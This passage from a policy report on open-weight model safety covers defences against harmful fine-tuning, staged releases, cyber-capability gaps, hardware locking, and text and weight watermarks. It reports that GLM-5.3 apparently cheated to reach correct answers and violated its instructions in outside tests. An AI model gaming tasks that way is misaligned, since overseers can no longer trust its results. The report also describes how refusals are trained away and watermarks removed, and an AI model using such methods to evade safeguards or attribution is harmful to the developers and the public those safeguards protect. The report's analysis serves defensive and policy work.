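The defences did better against weak attacks, which used little training and only a small share of harmful data. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harm score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 and left general knowledge about the same. This modest improvement would help companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident.

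### A stronger recent defence

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, presents PATCHER, one of the more promising recent methods. It responds to a weakness in earlier training of this kind, which prepared models only for short attacks because those were all it simulated, but simulating a long attack before every adjustment is very slow.

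PATCHER simulates a 300-step attack and records how far it moved each weight. It then reuses that record for the next 1,000 adjustments to the model. The training minimises

½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

where δ is the recorded change and L_safe is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. The first term makes the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before one. The researchers repeat the whole cycle 15 times, with a new attack each time.

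The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful answers and school maths. Afterwards, the protected model gave harmful answers to 18% to 27% of requests on three tests, compared with 39% to 59% for a model with ordinary safety training. Both models learned the maths about equally well. The protection also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, although the simulated attacks had changed only its weights.

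PATCHER took 55% longer than ordinary safety training when the attack and the defence ran at the same time on separate processors, and 125% longer when they did not. That seems affordable, since safety training is a small part of the cost of a large model. It is less certain how much PATCHER reduces general ability. The researchers mainly measured maths performance after fine-tuning, and TAR's problems became clear only when outsiders tested it on a wider range of tasks.

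The protection was much weaker against harmful data from an unfamiliar source. With one such dataset, harmful answers ranged from 16% to 71% across the three tests, compared with 25% to 76% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. These are the developers' own results on a small model, and the history of TAR is a good reason to wait for outside tests.

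Even a defence that stopped all harmful fine-tuning would leave other ways around a model's safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without changing the weights, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

Some researchers doubt that tamper resistance can achieve much. An essay called *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that no safeguard can cost more to remove than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker would choose the cheaper option. The practical limit is probably lower, since an attacker needs to teach the model only one dangerous subject rather than everything the original developer taught it.

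That limit is also falling. The essay uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these would make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many species at an estimated cost of $10 million. Three years of progress at that rate would reduce the cost to about $135,000. Hardware improvements alone would reduce it to about $3.6 million.

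Suppose a developer wants removing a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. By the same calculation, removing it today would have to cost about $27,000 if only hardware improves, or about $740,000 if methods improve as well. The essay estimates that the 10,000 steps in the Deep Ignorance study cost around $200, so even the lower target is more than a hundred times that amount.

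These figures are rough. Training methods improve unevenly, and the $200 estimate is for a model with about 7 billion weights. Each step costs more on a larger model, though a larger model may need fewer steps because it learns more from each example. The estimate covers only computing, not collecting the data or the expertise to use it. But AI agents are getting better at the engineering involved, so a lack of expertise will probably stop fewer people than it does now.

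The usual reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can defeat it. Most people who misuse a model won't spend weeks removing its safeguards, and a bank that fine-tunes a model for ordinary use isn't trying to remove them. The results with weak attacks support this. The essay itself says that delay has some value if others use the time to prepare defences.

Deterrence is unreliable because only one person has to pay to remove the safeguards before sharing the altered model with everyone else. A $10,000 computing bill is also unlikely to stop someone who can afford to build a biological weapon. Tamper resistance therefore seems most useful against accidental removal, because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own paperwork has no reason to look for a copy without safeguards.

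For that purpose, a safeguard's effect on ordinary work matters more than the number of steps it survives. A developer could reasonably spend twice as long on safety training to make its customers' fine-tuning safer. A defence like TAR, which left the model unable to do school maths, would be much harder to justify because customers would choose a different model.

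## What is gained by releasing a model in stages?

No built-in safeguard reliably survives tampering, so some developers try to reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. They first offer it as a hosted service, perhaps to a few people and then to everyone, and decide last whether to publish the weights. A staged release can have up to five steps, and the developer can stop at any of them.

| Step | What the developer can learn | New misuse |
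|---|---|---|
| Trusted testers use the hosted model | What experts can make it do, and what flaws it finds in real software | A tester, or a thief with a tester's password, abuses the access |
| The public uses it under monitoring | How ordinary users and abusers behave | Anyone can try jailbreaks until the host bans them |
| Customers fine-tune it on the host's computers | How good specialised versions get, and how far refusals weaken | Customers can train refusals away, though the host can still see what they do |
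| Approved users download the weights | How the model works inside, and how easily its safeguards come off | A user can run it unobserved or pass on a copy |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Only what people choose to report | Anyone can misuse it, permanently |

As long as the weights stay on the host's computers, the developer can reverse a stage of the release by closing accounts. Once approved users can download the weights, the developer can't make sure that they delete every copy. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of users. If each of 30 approved organisations had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. Letting researchers examine the weights on the developer's computers avoids much of this risk.

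### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines proposed a staged release in 2026, with a purpose for each stage. Security teams would get early access to the hosted model so they could find weaknesses and fix them. Vetted teams would then fine-tune it into defensive tools, as the winners of a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did when they fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would study the model's internals. The public would get monitored access before the weights were released, so the developer could see what people tried to do with the model while it was still able to stop them.

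Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness at less risk, because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step. Its benefits also depend on the customer's needs. Hosted fine-tuning may suit a firm that needs a model for legal drafting, but it doesn't suit a hospital that can't send its records to another company.

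At each stage, the developer is supposed to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The stages don't have to end in publication, and a model that is too risky now may become safe to publish as defences improve. This is sensible, but Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify the next step, what would stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework, but until then even a reckless developer could claim to follow the proposal.

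### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking.

Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, and all the gains in GLM-5.3 came from further training, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. Cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai had wanted some improvement, since it let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, Axios reported. But it hadn't intended the model to get so much better at building attacks that exploit them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

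The table gives percentage scores from the model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can turn a flaw into an attack, though only ExploitBench gives partial credit. The ExploitGym scores are for a six-hour limit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
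| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym | 4.5 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 33.7 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little, because a single run on 1,507 tasks can easily be off by a point. In the other two rows, which matter more, GLM-5.3 was far better than its predecessor at building attacks but still well behind the best hosted models.

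During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also opened a website about the more than 2,400 flaws that it says its GLM models have found. Over 1,000 of them were critical or high in severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for a GLM model to scan their code.

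On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building attacks, with no end date. Z.ai's restriction ended on August 28, when it published the weights.

### What two weeks could achieve

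In the model card, Z.ai reports benchmark scores and explains how to run the model, but doesn't describe any safety tests or say what it changed during the two weeks. The delay may have improved the safeguards, but it can't have improved them much, given how easily Fasano and colleagues got past them a month later.

Two weeks is long enough to train the refusals out of a copy of the model and measure what it can do. Partners can also use the model during that time to search their own code for flaws. Training a new base model on filtered data takes far longer, so if the tests had gone badly, Z.ai's realistic options would have been more refusal training or a longer delay.

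It's also too short to protect most of the people who might be attacked. Suppose a flaw has a fix, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. After two weeks about 29% would be safe, and after six months about 98%. The installation rate is invented, and the example leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix.

Most public checks by outsiders came too late to influence the decision to release the weights. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the release, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's analysis followed on September 29. At the end of October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

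### How far open models lag behind

Defenders also get time without anyone arranging a delay, because open models trail the best hosted ones. Defenders with access to the hosted models can look for flaws before attackers can run something similar in private. Anthropic used this gap deliberately when it gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April. They had four to five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and Z.ai's two weeks were a small part of that time.

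AISI published its first measurement of the lag in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks needed technical knowledge but little security experience, while the eight hardest were for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

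The institute also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to do the rest alone. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it just under seven months behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hosted models on cyber tasks.

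AISI's lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, combines the results of both kinds of test.

The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

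The simulated networks had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of what they could do to a well-run company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It tested models on few networks, and it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked the skill to attack or because it lost track of a long task. The July study also couldn't show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April.

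### A wide gap on the hardest tasks

The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggested that catching up with the best American models might take a while. UK AISI and CAISI gave it all 41 ExploitBench tasks, where the most serious result is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this on 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

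On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest hosted models did so in six or seven. An attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success, so the gap in average steps understates how dangerous Kimi K3 was.

The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to compare abilities but overstates what the public could do with those models at the time. The evaluation was also preliminary and used few tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from separate tests. Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but had no verified successes on Irregular's harder set.

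The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, the training data would have contained few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. In that case, a host's filters might slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other companies' models as well as to users.

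This is a conjecture, and even if it is right, the effect would be limited. A month later, GLM-5.3 closed about half the gap on ExploitBench after practising cyber tasks, and a developer that can set such tasks doesn't need another model's answers.

### The newest measurements

The lag seems to have changed little since July. Barry estimated GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general ability in early 2026.

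In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service in October, about four months after Anthropic's release, and published the weights in November, about five months after it.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to rank them. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each success cost about $42. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks. Nobody was defending the networks in these tests.

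Hosted models had already become more capable. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had described two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do this. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of today's best hosted models in 2027. The danger can therefore grow even if the lag stays at five months, because the open models that arrive are much more capable each time.

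### When a competitor publishes anyway

A delay achieves little if people can already download a similar model, as they could when Thinking Machines released Inkling. But no other open model in Z.ai's own comparison came close to GLM-5.3 at building attacks. A longer delay might have kept that level of ability off private computers for about ten weeks, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, or for less time if another developer had caught up sooner.

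Ten weeks would have helped defenders, but Z.ai alone would have borne the cost. That cost might not have been very high, because customers who couldn't download the model could still have paid to use it on Z.ai's service. But Z.ai would have risked losing people who choose its models because they can run them themselves.

A shared rule would ease the problem, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a principle from Moonshot that other developers could adopt. The company doesn't want open weights to extend what is possible in cyberattacks, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. This principle would stop an open-weight developer from getting far ahead of everyone else. But the public versions of those hosted models have filters and account bans, so an equally capable model without them still gives attackers something new. As with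 marginal risk, the baseline also rises as hosted models improve.

### When the date comes before the results

A staged release can easily become a formality. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American evaluators reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. The hosted stage had produced useful evidence in a week, but Moonshot had only four days left to act on it. Z.ai also announced the length of its delay at launch, before its partners could have finished testing.

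A developer that fixes the release date first can still give defenders some warning, but it has more or less already decided to publish. It would do better to announce which results would postpone publication. Refusal rates would be a poor basis for that decision, since people can remove refusals. For example, Z.ai could have promised to wait if a copy of the model without refusals completed a simulated network attack, or until software makers had fixed most of the serious flaws the model had found.

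The developer could also publish a different version from the one it hosts. For the open release of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training. On Moonshot's own test of building attacks against recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but the reduction was small. AISI's December results suggest that the released version was still capable enough to match Mythos 5.

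### Who gets early access

A developer that chooses trusted testers will probably start with large organisations, because it knows them and can check them easily. Small companies and volunteers may get no access until the developer releases the weights. A hosted model's filters can hinder even a well-known company, as they did Hugging Face after the July break-in.

The best reply is that large organisations maintain much of the software that everyone else uses. If a few engineers with early access repair a flaw in Linux or a popular browser, millions of people get the repair with their next update. The model's developer can also search other people's code for flaws, as Z.ai offered to do, which helps volunteers without giving anyone the weights.

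Neither approach does much to protect software that only one organisation uses. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. A hospital with a twenty-year-old booking system is unlikely to be chosen as a trusted tester. If it has to wait for the weights to be released, it can't start looking for flaws any earlier than attackers can.

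## Can a developer keep a technical hold on a model that runs elsewhere?

A developer may be able to let a hospital run a model on its own computers without publishing the weights, by sending a copy that works only on approved machines or only with help from the developer's server. If the weights do spread freely, the developer may still be able to recognise the model from the text it produces or from its weights.

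### Weights that unlock only on approved chips

Hardware locking ties a model to particular chips. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. Security engineers call this proof remote attestation, and it usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and vouches for the public key that goes with it.
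2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single line.
3. The developer's server sends a random number, and the chip signs both this number and the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The server checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved programs. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
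5. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can read. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even the machine's owner can't inspect.

If an administrator at the hospital added a line that copied the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the server wouldn't send the key.

The approved software could include a filter that the hospital couldn't leave out. The developer could also make the key expire every month, so that it could still withdraw the model. It would have more control than a developer usually has over a private installation, without seeing any of the hospital's prompts. The hospital could fine-tune the model only if the approved software allowed it.

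Casper and colleagues think locking would help at best in niche applications. They see the need for specialised, secure hardware as a big obstacle, especially for developers with little money. The lock also has to withstand every attack, because a customer who has the chip can spend months trying to break it, and one success would put the weights into circulation permanently.

### Models with missing layers

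A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In a split deployment, the developer gives the customer some of the layers and keeps the others on its own server. If a model has 60 layers, the customer might get the first 50. The customer's computer runs the text so far through those layers and sends the resulting numbers to the developer, whose server runs the last 10 layers and returns the next token.

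If a model is split so that the developer runs part of it, the developer can limit the customer's use or cut it off. The customer sends the developer numbers rather than text, but much of the security research on split models is about attacks that reconstruct the input from those numbers. A hospital therefore can't be sure that its records stay private.

Splitting a model also makes it slow. The model needs each token before it can start on the next, so every token requires another trip across the network. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 600-token answer takes 30 seconds longer. Researchers are looking for ways to send fewer and smaller messages, but they can't avoid the delay entirely.

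The main weakness of withholding some layers is that the customer can see their inputs and outputs and use these to train a replacement. Each 600-token answer provides 600 examples, so 10,000 answers provide six million. On small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, according to Casper and colleagues, and nobody knows much about how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that is hidden. A developer could keep more of the layers, but that would bring it closer to running an ordinary hosted service.

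### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version multiplies every number by a secret, say 7, so that 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Someone who doesn't know the secret can still add these to get 56, and someone who does can divide by 7 to get the answer, 8. Real schemes are much harder to break and can also multiply, which a language model needs, but every step takes far more computing than it would with unencrypted numbers.

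A developer could use homomorphic encryption for a partly open release by handing out encrypted weights and keeping the ability to encrypt inputs to itself. The user would send the developer a prompt, run the model on the encrypted prompt they got back, and presumably return the result for decryption, because a key that decrypted the result would also decrypt the weights. The developer would see every prompt. Most current work on the technique has the opposite aim of letting customers hide their data from a host.

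According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can in practice handle models with tens of millions of weights. The larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many. Even if the technique became fast enough, a developer would probably have little reason to choose it over ordinary hosting, which gives the same control with much less computing.

| | Approved chips | Split model | Encrypted weights |
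|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Weights that unlock only on certain machines | Some of the layers | Weights the user can run but not read |
| What stays secret | The key and the unlocked weights | The remaining layers | The key and the readable weights |
| Delay or cost | Special hardware, but little delay after start-up | A network trip for every token | Much more computing at every step |
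| Scale | In principle, any model the chips can hold | Security tests mostly on small models | Tens of millions of weights |
| Main weakness | Someone extracts the weights from a chip | The user trains replacement layers | Too slow for large models |

None of these amounts to publishing the weights, because the user can't run the whole model independently. They could be useful steps in a staged release, but they offer little to people who want a model that nobody can take away.

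### A watermark in the text

Once a model has spread, its developer may still want to recognise what it writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical watermark that readers can't see. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.

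In one setting, the watermark multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If the two were otherwise equally likely, the model would pick the green one 88% of the time. But a red token that originally had a 99.9% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", would still have a 99.3% chance, so the watermark rarely forces a bad choice.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. The test is

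z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- g is the number of green tokens among them.
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, which is also the share of green tokens to expect by chance.
- z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the expected count.

At γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z of about 4.2, which roughly one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance.

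Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a text as watermarked if its z-score was above 4, which should give about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. They detected 98.4% of watermarked texts 200 tokens long. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, such as passages it had memorised.

The watermark is harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, 50 tokens give a z-score of only 2.1, which about 1 in 60 unmarked texts would also reach. A z-score of 4 requires nearly 180 tokens.

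False alarms may also be more common than the formula predicts, as *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found for 200-token texts. Repetition is one possible cause. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human journalist who writes the name twenty times produces twenty green tokens. Counting each pair of tokens only once removes this cause.

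### The watermark on Claude

Anthropic began watermarking its new models' text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do equally well, a random number normally decides which one the model picks. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words, so somebody with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern.

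The watermark is sparse in factual passages and in code, where often only one token is right. This makes it a poor tool against cyberattacks, since much of what attackers want from a model is code. A match doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and it doesn't identify the user.

A complete rewrite also removes the watermark, and an unmarked open-weight model can do the rewriting. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested SynthID on a small Qwen model. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it detected 99% of the original watermarked texts, 82% after machine translation into French and back, and 7% after a heavy paraphrase.

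Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect one without the key, asking Claude thousands of times to write out a sentence containing a long number and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the number's last few digits. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

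A redesigned version found a pattern in Fable 5.1 and none in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. A Qwen model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar pattern, which makes the watermark the most likely explanation. Still, the test took a lot of work and gave an uncertain answer. A firm answer requires the key or a detection service, which Anthropic has promised.

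### Why someone who runs the model can switch it off

A language model only computes how likely each possible next token is. Separate software then picks one, and these watermarks are applied at that step. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who runs an open-weight model can instead pick the tokens with software that adds no watermark. This takes no fine-tuning and doesn't affect the quality of the text.

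Even customers of a hosted service can sometimes weaken a developer's technical controls a little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings for how the model picks tokens. Anthropic could remove those settings, but it couldn't change the software on somebody else's computer.

### Marks in the weights

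A watermark that still works when other people run the model has to be in the weights, where it slightly skews the model's output probabilities. The developer can train the model to imitate a watermarked one. In another method, called GaussMark, the developer adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps those numbers secret. To test a text, the developer works out which changes to these weights would make the text more likely, and checks whether those changes point in the same direction as the secret numbers.

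A third method, Unremovable, uses an extra component at the end of the model to add a fixed bias toward certain tokens, but a user can disable that component.

Gloaguen and colleagues put such marks into Llama 2 and then changed the model as ordinary users do. The table shows the percentage of texts in which they still found the mark, using a test that would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The last three columns show results after 500 steps of fine-tuning.

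| Mark | Unchanged | Compressed to 4 bits | Adapter, web text | All weights, web text | All weights, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the green-list watermark | 99 | 98 | 76 | 35 | 75 |
| Imitation of another watermark | 81 | 77 | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| GaussMark | 99 | 97 | 86 | 48 | 69 |
| Unremovable | 98 | 99 | 94 | 24 | 67 |

Compression did little damage to the marks, but training all the weights on general web text for 500 steps left every mark too weak to be of much use. This can happen even when nobody is trying to remove a mark. The results in the maths column look better partly because the test texts were news articles. The marks faded more on maths, which the model had just been trained on.

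Training a model on more watermarked data can make the watermark last longer. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked probabilities, instead of the usual 40 million, the watermark was still present in 97% of texts after 500 steps of further training on web text, compared with 87% for the usual amount. After 2,500 steps, it was present in 79% to 84% of texts, compared with 73%. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and nobody knows whether the extra training would be affordable for a large one.

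Newer marks survive paraphrasing better. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) change only a model's last layer. They sort contexts into groups by meaning, give each group its own green list, and adjust the layer to favour the right list in each context. Because a paraphrase has roughly the same meaning, it tends to get the same list. At a 1% false alarm rate, they detected 91% of paraphrased texts from a marked Llama 2.

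The researchers then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, one of the harmless datasets that weakened refusals in earlier experiments. The mark was still detectable in 100% of news texts but in only about 70% of answers to instructions. The second figure matters more because people would use such a model to answer instructions.

OpenStamp has two other drawbacks. It scores a text by comparing how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original. The typical score of an unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so there is no single false-alarm rate like that of the z-test. The developer also has to keep the original last layer secret. OpenAI couldn't use this method to mark gpt-oss now, because anyone can already download the unmarked version.

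MarkTune, proposed by Zhao, Wu and Block, starts with GaussMark and then trains the model with a reward for text that carries a strong watermark signal. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 96% of news texts from a Qwen model and 98% from Llama 2. Much of the signal remained after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning with an adapter. That is encouraging, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that adapters weaken watermarks much less than training that changes all the weights.

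These numbers matter to companies that build on other people's models. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content suggested that open-weight models should carry marks in their weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code lets a company rely on the model developer's mark, but the company remains responsible for complying, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A company that fine-tunes such a model may weaken the mark without noticing, so it would have to test for the mark again afterwards.

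### Secret questions

A developer can train its model to give an odd answer to a secret question. It can later check whether a rival's service runs on that model by asking the service that question. This requires only ordinary access to the service, not to its weights.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists ways such marks can fail. The service may filter out the strange question or the strange answer, or give the model standing instructions that interfere. Fine-tuning the model or merging it with another can also weaken the response.

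*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids strange questions. The model's writing carries a statistical mark only when it is about one subject, such as health. The developer asks many ordinary health questions and tests the answers together for the mark. In an experiment with 1,000 such questions, the mark was still detectable after someone had trained the model to follow instructions. A service could not easily block these questions without also refusing real customers.

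### Working out a model's ancestry

A developer that can get the weights of a suspected copy doesn't need a watermark, because it can compare them with its own model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Models trained from different random starting weights don't match this closely, even if they give similar answers.

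Because the units within a layer have no natural order, an investigator can test for coincidence by comparing the two models' layers, then shuffling one model's units at random and comparing again. If the real order gives a closer match than any of 9,999 shuffles, the chance of this happening with unrelated models is 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants to disguise a copy can shuffle its units without changing its answers, so a careful test first tries to line up the two models' units again.

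Resemblance alone doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Researchers have reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone, but Casper and colleagues think current methods can't do this for a site as large as Hugging Face, which may receive thousands of new models a day.

Errors also add up at that scale. If a site compared 3,000 uploads a day with 100 well-known base models, it would make 300,000 comparisons a day. A test that wrongly matched unrelated models once in 10,000 comparisons would produce about 30 false matches a day. The site would need a much stricter test, or staff to check each match before acting against a derivative.

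A model's ancestry is harder still to trace when its weights are an average of several models' weights. Such averaging is common, and existing methods can't reliably measure how much each parent contributed. A model trained on another model's answers, as the White House's science adviser alleged Kimi K3 was, has its own weights, so comparing weights doesn't reveal the connection.

A watermark in a model's text may reveal that another model was trained to imitate that text. In one MarkTune experiment, an unmarked model that learned to imitate a watermarked one picked up most of the watermark. However, the imitator had the same design as the watermarked model and access to its full probabilities. A competitor working only from published answers would have neither.

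Developers could also document a model's origins themselves. With cryptographic proofs of training, a developer could show, for example, that it had excluded certain data, without revealing the data it did use. These proofs currently take far too much computing for models with billions of weights.

### What a match proves

| Evidence | What a match suggests | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark added when the software picks tokens | Software with the developer's key helped produce the text | Who asked for it, and how much a person wrote |
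| Mark in the weights, found in a text | The marked model, a derivative or an imitator helped produce it | Which of these it was, and who ran it |
| Secret question | A service uses the model or a derivative | Who changed the model |
| Comparison of weights | Two models share an ancestor | Who uses either of them |

These methods can indicate that a text came from a marked model, but they can't show that a person wrote it. A text with a low score may have come from an unmarked model, or from a marked one and then been rewritten.

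A developer can narrow down who used a model by giving each approved customer a copy with a different mark. MarkTune seems suitable for this, since texts made with one key trigger the test for another key about as rarely as unmarked texts do. But the developer would have to test a leaked text against every customer's key. With 30 customers and a 1% false-alarm rate for each key, an unrelated text has a 26% chance of matching at least one key. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,000 for each key, and the developer would need longer texts to achieve it.

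Even a correct match would identify only the customer whose copy produced the text. It couldn't show whether an employee or a thief had used that copy. With published weights, everyone downloads the same file, so there is no customer to identify. To find out who used the model, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as a seized computer, a payment or a witness.

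## What can hosting sites, licences and laws still do?

A developer that has published a model's weights depends on other organisations to limit misuse. Suppose someone removes GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the altered model to Hugging Face. A small company downloads it and sells access, and a customer uses the service to break into a bank.

| Point | Who could act | What they could do | What limits them |
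|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Hosting site | Reject, label or remove the model | The uploader can use another site |
| Download | Hosting site | Ask who wants the model and why | Anyone with a copy can share it |
| Use of rented processors | Cloud provider | Close the account | It may not know what the customer is running |
| Sale of access | The small company, as deployer | Filter requests, keep logs, ban customers | Strict controls may drive customers away |
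| After the break-in | Court or regulator | Punish the attacker, or order the company to pay or stop | Somebody has to find them first |

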